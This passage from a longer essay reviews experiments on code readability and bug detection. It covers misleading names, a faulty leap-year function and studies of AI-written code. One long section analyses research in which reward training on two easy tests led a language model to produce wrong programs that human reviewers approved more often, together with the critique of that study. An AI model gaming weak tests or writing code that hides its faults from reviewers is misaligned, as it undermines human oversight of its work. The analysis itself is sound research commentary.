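| Text | `searchChars` | `replaceChars` | Replacing characters (correct) | Replacing the whole string (misreading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pan` | `an` | `op` | `pop` | `pop` |
| `banana` | `an` | `op` | `bopopo` | `bopopa` |

A reviewer with the wrong idea who tried only `pan` would see the result they expected.

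Another method shortens a text by cutting out its middle. It stores a length, which is a number, in a variable called `targetSting`, a misspelling of "targetString". One developer who had the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another reached a wrong answer, while everyone who began with letters instead of names succeeded in about the same time. Participants also asked "length of what?" about the method's `length` parameter. Van der Werf, Hermans and colleagues (2024) likewise warn that such general names can mislead.

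In his thesis on the experiment, Avidan concludes that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only a handful of people per method. The developers who began with letters instead of names did see the bad names eventually, so the comparison is not quite between bad names and no names. Reading the code before seeing those names may have protected them. The developers were also explaining working code, so the experiment did not test whether bad names make people miss bugs. Still, the researchers did not choose the methods for their bad names, and half of them had bad names. Six methods are too few to show how common the problem is, but it evidently occurs in widely used code.

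### Names that contradict the code

`targetSting` is an example of a linguistic antipattern, a name or comment that contradicts what the code does. Venera Arnaoudova and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 17 kinds. These are some of them, with illustrations:

| Antipattern | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A "set" method that returns a value | `setFirstIndexOfAny` finds a position and returns it |
| A plural name for a single thing | `currentValues` holds one number |
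| A singular name for a collection | `potentialString` holds a list of strings |
| A comment opposite to the code | The comment describes the *last* match, but the code finds the first |
| A comment with a condition that the code lacks | The comment gives some matches priority, but the code treats all matches alike |

Names can misdescribe a program's logic as well as its data. Newman, Peruma and colleagues (2025), in *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names Containing Closed Syntactic Category Words*, point out how much small words contribute to names such as `warn_if_error` and `find_all_textures`. If the first function warns every time, or the second stops at the first texture, its name describes a condition or a loop that the code doesn't contain.

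*Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers' Cognitive Load* (Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such contradictions make bugs harder to find. The researchers recruited 25 undergraduate and graduate students and used three Java methods of 30 to 40 lines from open-source projects. Each method contained a one-line bug, and the researchers told participants it was there. Each method had four versions: one clean, one with linguistic antipatterns, one with poor structure, and one with both. The poor structure included misplaced brackets, bad indentation, and extra variables and conditions.

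Participants wore a headband that shines near-infrared light into the forehead to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain. The researchers used the reading to measure cognitive load, or mental effort. An eye tracker recorded which word each person was looking at, so they could match effort to particular names.

| Version | Bugs found | Average time | Cognitive load compared with the clean version |
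|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13 of 17 (76%) | 3 min 21 s | |
| Linguistic antipatterns | 13 of 20 (65%) | 5 min 13 s | Significantly higher |
| Poor structure | 11 of 20 (55%) | 4 min 3 s | No significant difference |
| Both | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 min 57 s | No significant difference |

(These counts add up to 45 bugs found, although the paper's text gives a total of 44.)

Antipatterns raised cognitive load most at the misleading names, but also elsewhere in the method, which fits the idea that a false name disrupts the reader's understanding of the whole program. Participants in all three altered groups found fewer bugs and took longer on average, but the paper gives no significance test for the success rates. The difference between 13 of 17 and 13 of 20 could easily be chance, while the drop to 8 of 18 is more suggestive of a real effect.

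Poor structure was associated with a lower success rate than antipatterns were, but not with a significant rise in mental effort. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some participants saw obviously messy code and reported a bug before understanding it. If so, the mess made them suspicious without helping them find the real problem.

Low effort can also mean that a reader has misread the code. Four participants showed less cognitive load on the version with both kinds of problem than on the clean one, and all four failed to find the bug. People who thought they had found the bug tended to rate the task as easier, even when they were wrong. A reviewer's sense that a program was easy to follow is therefore a poor reason to trust their verdict on it.

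The comparison between bad language and bad structure is imperfect. The structural version also had fewer comments, and its names lost the capital letters that separate words, so `searchStrings` became `searchstrings`. Five of the students had never used Java. Some of the antipatterns were also tied to the planted bugs. The misleading name `currentValues` was part of the bug in one method, and a false comment about the starting value of `resultIndex` was directly involved in the bug in another. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from false names and comments that distracted readers, and how much came from those that obscured the bug itself.

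In a large study cited by Fakhoury's team, Emad Aghajani and colleagues examined Java libraries and the projects that use them. They found that linguistic antipatterns were associated with a 29% higher likelihood of introducing bugs, but a closer look at individual cases did not reveal why.

### Whether readers check the comments

Readers can ignore comments, unlike names, which appear wherever the code uses them. A comment usually appears once, and programmers vary in how much attention they pay to it. Scanniello's team describes an earlier observational study in which professionals, compared with students, preferred to work from the code and its names rather than the comments.

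Readers seem to turn to explanations when they can't understand the code from its names. In the experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues, people spent longer on the opening comment when the code used letters or abbreviations. When Avidan and Feitelson gave people a method that calls an unfamiliar library function, everyone who began with letters read that function's documentation, and nobody who had the original names did. Skipping the explanation is sensible when the names are good, but when they are misleading, the people who most need a correct explanation may not read it because they think they already understand the code.

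These experiments show little about the effect of a missing comment, because neither compared otherwise identical programs with and without one. Fakhoury's team removed comments only as part of the structural changes, and Avidan and Feitelson removed them for all participants.

They reveal more about comments that contradict the code, which can happen in two ways. In the first, the code is right and the comment is wrong, perhaps because someone changed the code and forgot to update the comment. Fakhoury's participants saw a comment like this, because the researchers had added a condition to the method's description that was missing from the code. Six participants flagged it afterwards, and all six said they had searched the code for the condition without finding it. They did check the comment, which took them time, but they knew the method contained a bug, and a missing condition is a plausible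 one.

In the second case, the comment correctly describes what the code should do, but the code is wrong. This was the norm in the experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues. One function had a comment explaining that it joins two lists of the same length, but given [1, 2] and [3, 4], the faulty code returned [1, 2, 4, 0]. Readers who treated the comment as a specification could use it to find the defect.

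Reviewers without a warning do this less reliably. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order, 54 of the 106 participants missed the contradiction between the comment about membership discounts and the code below it. The experiment had no version without the comment, so we can't tell whether the comment helped the people who found the bug or reassured the people who missed it. Still, putting the correct rule next to a faulty line is often not enough for reviewers to notice the bug.

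### A leap-year function with convincing names

Consider the faulty leap-year function again, now with better presentation:

```python
def is_gregorian_leap_year(year):
    # Century years are leap years only if divisible by 400.
    is_ordinary_century = year % 100 == 0
    return year % 4 == 0 and not is_ordinary_century
```

The comment is correct. The function's name is specific, and the last line reads almost like an English statement of the rule: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 and is not an ordinary century. The fault is in the line between them. An "ordinary century" ought to be a century year that isn't divisible by 400, but the code gives that name to every century year. For the year 2000, the code and a reader who trusts the name part ways immediately:

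| Expression | What the code computes | What the reader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| `is_ordinary_century` | True, because 2000 is divisible by 100 | False, because 2000 is divisible by 400 |
| `year % 4 == 0` | True | True |
| Result | False | True |

The correct line would be:

```python
    is_ordinary_century = year % 100 == 0 and year % 400 != 0
```

With letters for names and no comment, the faulty function looks like this:

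```python
def f(y):
    a = y % 100 == 0
    return y % 4 == 0 and not a
```

Both versions give the same answer for every year and pass tests on 2023, 2024 and 1900. Almost anyone would call the first more readable. Which version makes the bug easier to find depends on what the reviewer already knows.

A reviewer who has never heard of the 400-year rule could catch the bug in the second version only by luck. The first version has the rule in a comment, so a reviewer who compares the comment with the code line by line will see that the code never checks for 400.

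A reviewer who knows the rule may find the bug more easily in the second version, because the missing 400 reveals it once they realise the function is about leap years. In the first version, the comment mentions 400, which hides the most obvious sign of the bug. Someone skimming can see the number there, see a variable whose name seems to handle the exception, and approve the function.

Polishing a program can therefore make reviewers less likely to find its bug, even as it makes the code easier to read. The experiments make this plausible, since two of the four developers who saw misleading names from the start ended up with a wrong explanation of the `replaceChars` method, and false beacons tended to mislead Wiedenbeck's readers. But none of the naming experiments compared how well unsuspecting reviewers found the same bug in polished and plain code. We don't know how often polishing code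 hides bugs in practice. For many bugs, such as the one in the login function, better names plainly help.

In the login function, each name matches the value it holds, so the faulty comparison stands out. But in the leap-year function, `is_ordinary_century` describes what the author meant to compute, so every line that uses it repeats the author's mistake. A reviewer can guard against this by reading the right-hand side of an assignment before accepting the name on the left. The comment can also suggest test inputs. It gives a special rule for years divisible by 400, so 2000 is an obvious year to test, and it exposes the bug.

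## The experiment on feedback-trained models whose wrong programs passed review

Few experiments on hard-to-read code have asked people to judge programs that might be right or wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this with programs written by a language model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025). They trained the model on a weak automatic reward and compared how people judged its programs before and after. After the training, people approved wrong programs much more often, and those programs were also less readable. The researchers argue that being harder to read helped the programs mislead reviewers.

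### A reward for passing two easy tests

The researchers started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a code-writing model with about seven billion parameters. They took their problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Each problem has a description, a sample solution and, on average, 34 unit tests. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

They first trained the model to imitate the sample solutions to 2,148 problems. I'll call the result the initial model. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems, with an automatic reward of 1 or 0 for each program.

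Ideally, the reward would have come from a second model trained to predict human verdicts, but the researchers didn't have enough verdicts to train one. Instead, they ran a pilot study to see how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators often relied on simple tests they wrote themselves, on average 2.4 per program. They avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers, for which the right answer is hard to work out by hand.

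To imitate this habit, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They treated a test as simple if many of the initial model's programs could pass it. A wrong program could therefore earn a reward of 1, as the faulty leap-year function would.

The reward, which was based on two easy tests, predicted the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as another evaluator did, and better than actual correctness did. Its correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 for actual correctness.

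The term RLHF only loosely describes the programming half of the study, because nobody rated programs during training, although human habits shaped the reward. The other half, on answering questions about long texts, used rewards learned from human judgements.

### Ten evaluators with ten minutes per program

The researchers hired 20 evaluators, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python. After each had judged ten programs as practice, the researchers kept ten evaluators and dropped the others, who seemed to be cheating with ChatGPT or were careless, for example by testing programs with inputs in the wrong format.

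In the main study, an evaluator saw a problem and a program and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. Evaluators could run the program on any input, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot. They didn't know whether a program came from the initial model or the trained one, and nobody judged the same problem twice.

Evaluators chose from five answers, ranging from certain that the program was wrong to certain that it was correct. The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection. A verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if mistaken, a verdict given with 75% confidence paid $4 or $2, and "unsure" paid $2. Someone with no idea would earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence, so it rarely made sense to admit doubt. The researchers discouraged "unsure" on purpose and warn against reading the confidence levels as true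 probabilities. Evaluators also had less reason for caution than a workplace reviewer might have, since approving a bug cost them no more than rejecting good code.

The sample contained 250 problems. On 200 of them, the initial and trained models had both succeeded or both failed, in balanced numbers. The researchers calculated the false approval rate only from the problems that both models got wrong, which probably numbered about 100. This prevents differences in problem difficulty from distorting the comparison.

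| | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts of either kind | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 s | 558 s |

Evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained on feedback, although the share of correct programs had barely increased. They misjudged nearly half of the trained model's programs, which is little better than chance.

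Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. A statistical test comparing each evaluator's two error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. The paper doesn't report how often evaluators rejected correct programs, so it is unclear whether they also became more likely to approve correct ones.

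The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs, so reduced effort doesn't explain why they got worse. But they were already using nine of their ten minutes on the initial model's programs, which left little room to slow down for harder code the way readers did in the studies that Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled. This experiment doesn't show how they would have done with an hour.

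### Two wrong programs for the same problem

Wen and colleagues illustrate the change with pairs of wrong programs. In one problem, a list contains only the numbers 1 and −1. Each query gives a start and end position, and the program must answer 1 if rearranging the whole list could make the numbers between those positions add up to 0, and 0 otherwise.

A stretch adds up to 0 only if half its numbers are 1 and half are −1, so its length must be even. The list must also contain enough of each number to fill half the stretch. The positions matter only because they determine the length.

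The initial model's program sorts the list and then calls a helper function, meaning a small named function that does one part of the job. Here is the program's central part with clearer names, leaving out two conditions that never apply:

```python
a.sort()

def check(start, end):
    if a[start - 1] + a[end - 1] == 0:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The function checks only the two ends of the stretch in the sorted list and ignores everything between them. According to the paper, evaluators could easily find the error because the function isolates it.

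The trained model's program has no helper function. It sorts the queries by their end positions and then works through the list, keeping a running total. This is its main part, again with clearer names and some redundant code removed:

```python
for i in range(n):
    total += a[i]
    while queries and queries[0][1] <= i:
        start, end = queries.pop(0)
        if total - a[start - 1] == 0:
            answers.append(1)
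        else:
            answers.append(0)
while queries:
    queries.pop(0)
    answers.append(0)
```

Subtracting a single number from the running total doesn't give the sum of the stretch, and the current sum is irrelevant anyway because the list can be rearranged. The program also gives its answers in the order of the sorted queries instead of the order in which they were asked. The code still looks sensible because a running total is a familiar way to add up part of a list. The full version makes the errors harder to see because it updates a counter and stores each query's original position but never uses either.

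The last three lines contain a simpler mistake. Positions in the problem start at 1, but `i` starts at 0 and never reaches `n`. A query that ends at the last number in the list therefore stays in the queue until the final loop, which always gives 0 as the answer.

Tracing both programs on small inputs shows how a tester could reject one and approve the other:

| List | Query | Correct answer | Initial model's program | Trained model's program |
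|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who tried only the first two inputs would catch the initial model's mistake but not the trained model's. The trained model's program fails the last test, the smallest possible case where the answer is 1. According to the paper, the program passed every test its evaluator wrote, so the evaluator can't have tried that case. The program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for this problem, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program.

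### What the other examples show

Among the wrong programs in the study, those from the trained model had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. The paper's text doesn't specify whether the researchers totalled or averaged complexity across functions, which affects the size of the increase. In the original code for the list problem, the `check` function scores 4 and the rest of the initial program scores 2. The trained model's program scores 8, ignoring a tiny unnamed function used for sorting. Complexity therefore rises from 6 to 8 if totalled, or from 3 to 8 if averaged.

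The paper prints the two models' programs side by side for several problems. The table below compares four of these pairs, with the initial model's figure first. The counts of lines, decision points and functions come from the printed code and exclude blank lines and unnamed functions.

| Problem | Lines | Decision points | Functions defined | APPS tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List queries | 16 → 24 | 4 → 7 | 1 → 0 | 58.3% → 26.8% |
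| Text editor | 14 → 27 | 3 → 7 | 3 → 0 | 0% → 26.8% |
| Parallel lines | 17 → 34 | 5 → 11 | 0 → 0 | 58.1% → 32.6% |
| Winter tyres | 13 → 10 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 34.2% → 44.7% |

All four of the trained model's programs passed every test their evaluators wrote. Three are clearly longer and more tangled than the initial versions.

The winter-tyres program is an exception. In this problem, tyres wear out after a fixed number of days. The trained model's program counts the days below freezing, divides by the number of days a set lasts, and rounds up. It is short and plain, with as many decision points as the initial program and fewer lines, so tangled code was not the reason the review went wrong. The program passed three tests from its evaluator, including one that the initial program failed.

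The text-editor example shows that tidy code can be bad too. The task is to find the longest word outside parentheses and count the words inside them. The initial program has a function called `words_inside_parentheses` that adds up characters instead of counting words. The evaluator didn't need to notice the misleading name, because the program failed the first test. The trained model's program has a condition that leads to the same two lines whether it is true or false, which adds a decision point without changing what the program does.

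In the parallel-lines problem, a program gets the heights of a row of evenly spaced points and must decide whether two separate parallel lines can together pass through all of them, with at least one point on each line. The initial program sorts the heights and mostly checks whether they are positive or negative. The signs are irrelevant, since moving every point up by the same amount can't change the answer. The program still passed 58.1% of the tests, presumably because every answer is either "Yes" or "No". The share of tests passed is therefore a poor guide to how close a program is to being right.

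The trained model's program for this problem has 34 lines of nested conditions, and according to the paper, evaluators struggled to follow it and turned to tests instead. But one bug appears in its third line, before any of the nesting:

```python
if n == 3:
    print("Yes")
```

Three points at heights 1, 2 and 3 lie on a single straight line, so the right answer for them is "No". A reviewer could have found this bug without understanding any of the code below it. Perhaps the look of the whole program discouraged the evaluator from reading it closely, or perhaps the evaluator read the line and didn't think of that case.

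### Whether unreadable code caused the approvals

Wen and colleagues propose that evaluators who couldn't follow a program's tangled logic had to rely on a few simple tests instead of reading the code. The model's training had rewarded it for passing simple tests, so its wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests too, and the evaluators approved them.

Each step is plausible, and the team lead who trusted automatic tests on very large changes described a similar habit. The evaluators explained their verdicts in writing, and some explanations fit this account. But the paper gives only selected examples and doesn't count how many reviews followed this pattern.

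Test-passing alone could explain much of the result. If evaluators never read the code and approved any program that passed two or three easy tests of their own, training a model to pass two easy tests would raise their false approval rate however clearly the model wrote. The real evaluators did read some code, but the pilot study showed that they already relied heavily on tests before the model received this training. Less readable code could have increased that reliance, but it can't explain why they used tests in the first place.

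The extra tests that evaluators wrote for the trained model's programs don't show which explanation is right either, because both would lead to more tests. Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed an evaluator's first test, which left little reason to write another. When a program passes the first test, the evaluator has a reason to write a second, whether the code is tangled or simple.

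More fundamentally, the researchers never varied readability while keeping the bug the same. The two programs in each pair attempt the same problem but contain different mistakes. The trained model's mistakes tend to survive easy tests, which would make them harder to find even in well-written code. To isolate the effect of readability, researchers could rewrite a wrong program clearly, without changing its output for any input, and show each version to different reviewers.

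The evaluators could also reject a program without testing it or fully understanding it. They often began by looking for code that might fail in an extreme case, such as a line that could read past the end of a list. The initial model wrote more lines of this kind than the trained model. In one example, its program contained `l[ind+1]`, which would crash if `ind` was the last position in the list, so the evaluator quickly rejected it. The trained model's program had no such line, and it passed both of the tests its evaluator wrote. A third possible reason for the rise in false approvals, separate from tangled code, is that the trained model's programs had fewer obvious faults.

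This shortcut can lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason. In a problem about giving change to people in a queue, evaluators rejected a program because, according to the paper, `b[i-1]` and `b[i-2]` would go outside the list. But position −1 in Python means the last item, so for the first person in the queue the code would normally read the last person's banknote instead of crashing. The program was wrong because of a different fault from the one the paper describes.

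### Why the code became more tangled

The paper labels some of the examples "obfuscation", which usually means making code hard to understand on purpose. The training gave the model no reason to do that, because the reward came from running two tests, and a test gives the same result for clear and confusing code. No reviewer's verdict affected the reward, so the model could not have learned from this training that confusing code gets approved.

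Passing the tests could have made the code more complicated as a side effect. A program that handles a few easy inputs correctly may need more conditions than one that fails immediately. The text-editor example fits this explanation, since the initial program passed no APPS tests. Special cases for small inputs are another easy way to pass simple tests. The `n == 3` condition in the parallel-lines program may be one of these shortcuts, since three is the smallest number of points the problem allows, but the paper doesn't trace where the condition came from.

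The reward also did not encourage tidy code. The initial model had learned to imitate human solutions, and further training could change that style without lowering the reward. Either cause would make the code harder for reviewers to read, so the risk exists even if the model doesn't intend to mislead them.

The researchers also tried probing, which looks for signs of misleading behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code when given a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the model in this study. Wen and colleagues conclude that a detector that works on deliberately built deception may miss deception that arises by accident. Alternatively, the model may have had no internal sign of deception to find, because it was only writing bad programs that passed easy tests.

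### Rewarding programs for passing every test

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the training with a reward for passing all the APPS tests instead of the two simplest, and had people judge programs for 160 of the 250 problems. The model wrote more correct programs, and false approvals rose much less than with the weak reward. On the programming task, evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

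This result is good evidence that the weak reward caused most of the harm. If reinforcement learning always made wrong programs more convincing, the stricter reward should have had a similar effect. The result also shows that the training method could improve the model when the reward measured correctness properly.

The result is weaker evidence about readability, because the appendix doesn't report helper functions or complexity for this model. If its programs were just as tangled but people judged them accurately, that would weaken the idea that tangled code misled the evaluators. If they were cleaner, both explanations would remain open. The strict reward didn't depend on readability either, unlike training methods that reward a model for output a weaker checker can verify.

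Given the appendix, a reader might also ask why anyone would use only two tests when 34 are available. The researchers chose this weak reward to imitate hurried human judges, so the main experiment shows what can happen when developers have only a quick, incomplete check, but not how often they are in that position.

### The dispute over the training setup

The main criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the study but noticed odd results when they reran its code. They accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people. But they object that the original paper presents its setup as standard, when they believe flaws in it probably inflated the results.

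Their concern about the programming task is the limits on length. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the published training code, the model could read only the first 384 tokens of each problem and write at most 384 tokens in reply. The input limit cut off between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions. The original paper doesn't mention this.

Chandna and colleagues suggest two ways the limits could have made the code harder to read. A program that ran past the limit would lose its ending and probably fail, so the model might learn to write denser code. If part of a description was missing, the model might add conditions to cover cases it couldn't read about.

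The printed examples do little to support the idea that the model was saving space. In three of the four pairs in the table, the trained model's program is at least 50% longer than the initial one, and in the parallel-lines problem it is twice as long. The limit might still have discouraged helper functions, which take a few extra lines to define and call. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate particular points, so the examples may not be typical of programs close to the limit.

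The second suggestion is harder to dismiss, because a model that has seen only part of a problem's description can't reliably solve it but may still pass two easy tests. That would widen the gap between reward and correctness. However, correctness improved when the researchers rewarded the model for passing every test. If that run used the same limits, missing text didn't prevent the model from learning to write more correct programs, and the limits alone didn't cause the large rise in false approvals.

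The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the programming effect. The two flaws that they call major bugs are both in the question-answering task, where the model usually received too little of a story to answer the question, and the model that scored its answers received none of the story.

Their failed replication was also on question answering. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could read much longer texts, and changed the instructions. Accuracy then rose to over 70% during training, instead of staying near chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The replication seriously challenges the paper's claims about question answering, but the critique's suspicion about the programming results, though reasonable, isn't backed by a contrary result.

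Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen's team alongside one version of their critique. Wen's team says that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate and meant to imitate the limits of real human judges, such as the limited time people have to write tests for programs. The team still describes the result as unintended because they never instructed the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or directly rewarded deception. They add that common training software also cuts off long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading AI developers may still have this problem.

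The reply is convincing about the two-test reward, which the original paper describes openly and justifies with the pilot study. It is weaker on the length limits. Other developers also cut off their texts, but that doesn't show that the limits had no effect here, and the reply includes no new experiment to test this. Wen's team agrees that the effect of such details deserves study.

Developers can remove the length limits by using models that read longer texts, as the critics did for question answering. But if the reward is based on two easy tests, a wrong program that passes both would still get full marks. The programming result is therefore most relevant to newer models whose training tests are as incomplete as the ones a hurried reviewer would write.

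## What AI-written code looks like: simpler, longer or more tangled

Wen and colleagues' model wrote more tangled programs after training, but it was one small model solving competition problems. Whether AI-written code in general is hard to read depends partly on how much the model writes. Single functions that models write from a description are on average shorter and simpler than a human programmer's, but when models build a program and keep adding to it, the code becomes repetitive and a few functions grow very large. Most of this evidence comes from automatic measurements, which are only weakly related to how well people understand code.

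### Single functions

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared about 507,000 human-written functions from GitHub with versions by three models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, from April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Newer models have replaced all three. Each model worked from the short description the human programmer had attached to the function. The "flagged" columns give the share of functions in which a scanning tool found a pattern associated with security flaws.

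| Author | Python: lines | Python: cyclomatic | Python: flagged | Java: lines | Java: cyclomatic | Java: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.7 | 4.0 | 5.6% | 13.4 | 3.5 | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 2.5 | 8.0% | 8.4 | 2.4 | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek | 5.2 | 2.0 | 8.0% | 6.7 | 1.8 | 19.6% |
| Qwen | 4.5 | 1.8 | 5.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.1% |

The AI versions were between a third and two thirds as long as the human ones, and had fewer branches. The AI-written Python functions also had fewer decision points per ten lines, 1.9 to 2.1 compared with 2.3 in the human code. Their complexity scores per ten lines were higher, at 3.6 to 4.1 compared with 3.1, but every function starts with a score of 1 even if it has no branches, which inflates the figure for short functions.

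It is less clear that the AI versions did the same job. The researchers analysed the code without running it, and a short description rarely covers everything a function in a real project has to do. Many of the AI versions ignored some of their inputs. A checking tool found 213,264 unused inputs in Qwen's Python functions, 111,703 in DeepSeek's and 32,992 in ChatGPT's. Part of that gap is probably because the researchers gave Qwen and DeepSeek the first line of the original function, which lists its inputs, while ChatGPT saw only the description. Even so, a function that ignores an input may well be simpler because it does less. Cotroneo and colleagues warn that low complexity may mean the code misses edge cases.

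They also describe the AI-written code as more repetitive, partly because it used fewer distinct words and symbols (about 63,000 in ChatGPT's Python, compared with 71,000 in the human code). This is weak evidence, since the human code was nearly twice as long and so had more room for variety.

The security results show that simple code can still be dangerous. The scanner found 13,419 places in ChatGPT's Python where an outsider might be able to run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human code. A line such as `os.system("ping " + address)` is short and clear, but on many systems, entering `; ls` after the address makes the computer run a second command. A reviewer who doesn't know about this kind of attack could understand the line and still approve it.

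*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 126 studies and now runs to June 2026. Researchers most often reported functional and stability bugs, roughly wrong behaviour and crashes. A substantial share came from hallucination, where a model makes something up, such as a library that doesn't exist. These rankings partly reflect what researchers chose to look for.

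How hard the bugs are to notice matters more for review. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who considered syntax errors the easiest to fix and found misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases harder to diagnose. The missing 400-year rule in the leap-year function is an omitted edge case.

### Programs that agents keep extending

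A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself, so it can change a whole project. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems whose requirements grow over 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to more programming languages and kinds of search. At each stage, the agent sees only the new requirements and the code it has already written.

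The researchers tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, which also have newer successors. They compared the results with 473 human-run Python repositories, using two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate erosion, the researchers first give each function a weight:

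weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 16, and four functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 4 each. The large function weighs 16 × 10 = 160 and the small ones weigh 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or 67%. Splitting the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less would reduce erosion to 0, even if a reviewer then had to follow the logic from piece to piece.

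| Code | Verbosity | Erosion | Stages fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | 19% | 34% | |
| All agents, no advice on style | 44% | 68% | |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, no advice | 46% | 64% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, told to avoid clutter | 31% | 42% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4, no advice | 33% | 51% | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.4, told to avoid clutter | 24% | 28% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5, no advice | 32% | 49% | 14.8% |
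| GPT 5.5, told to avoid clutter | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |

The agents' code was about twice as verbose and eroded as the human code, and usually got worse as programs grew. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of one helper function for all of them. Repetition like this may encourage reviewers to skim.

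The comparison with human code isn't entirely fair. The researchers based some of the 137 patterns in their verbosity measure on wasteful code they had seen and on complaints from social media, so the measure may detect agents' habits better than people's. Erosion can be high in a small program simply because one function does most of the work. The researchers also report that agents' code deteriorated five to seven times faster per step than human code, but the steps aren't equivalent. Each agent step added a feature, whereas a step in a human repository ran from one randomly sampled saved change to the next, which could involve very little work or a lot.

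When the researchers gave the agents instructions listing bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the human average, and GPT 5.5 came close to the human level of verbosity. Users can therefore avoid much of the clutter by giving such instructions. The instructions mostly didn't stop the code from getting worse with each stage, and GPT 5.5 got fewer stages fully right with them than without. The figures without instructions come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate that loss.

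### Why agents write extra code

One likely cause is that models imitate the public code they learn from, which contains bugs and clumsy writing. According to Cotroneo and colleagues, Improta and others found that a model generated better code after they removed low-quality functions from its training data. That finding doesn't explain why agents' programs are about twice as eroded as the public repositories in the *SlopCodeBench* comparison.

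Another explanation, so far only a conjecture, is that some training runs a model's code and rewards the model when the code passes tests. The model loses its reward if the code crashes, but adding a needless check reduces the reward little or not at all, so models may learn to guard against everything, including situations that can't arise.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) contains an example of such a check. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A human and an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now superseded, each wrote a JavaScript function that extracts part of a text while treating each emoji as one character. The agent's function begins by checking that all three inputs have the right type, which the human version doesn't do. It then continues (without its comments):

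```javascript
breaks = findAllBreaks( str );
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
    return '';
}
```

`breaks` is a list of the places where one character ends and the next begins. A list can't have fewer than 0 items, so `count` is at least 1 and the condition is never true. The check appears to handle empty text, but the code further down already does that correctly. A reviewer has to work this out or trust a check that does nothing.

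The agent's version has 15 decision points, and the human's has 9. Three of the agent's 15 check input types, and two have no effect. The type checks may be useful because they produce clear error messages, but they add to what a reviewer has to read.

One function can't show that test-based rewards caused the extra checks. After such training, the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment wrote more complicated code and fewer lines that looked likely to crash, as the conjecture would predict. But GPT 5.5 had the highest score in *SlopCodeBench* and the lowest verbosity and erosion, which counts against the idea that rewards for passing tests always produce clutter. Claude Opus, however, became slightly more verbose between versions 4.5 and 4.7 (43% to 48%). The models differ in too many other ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of the reward.

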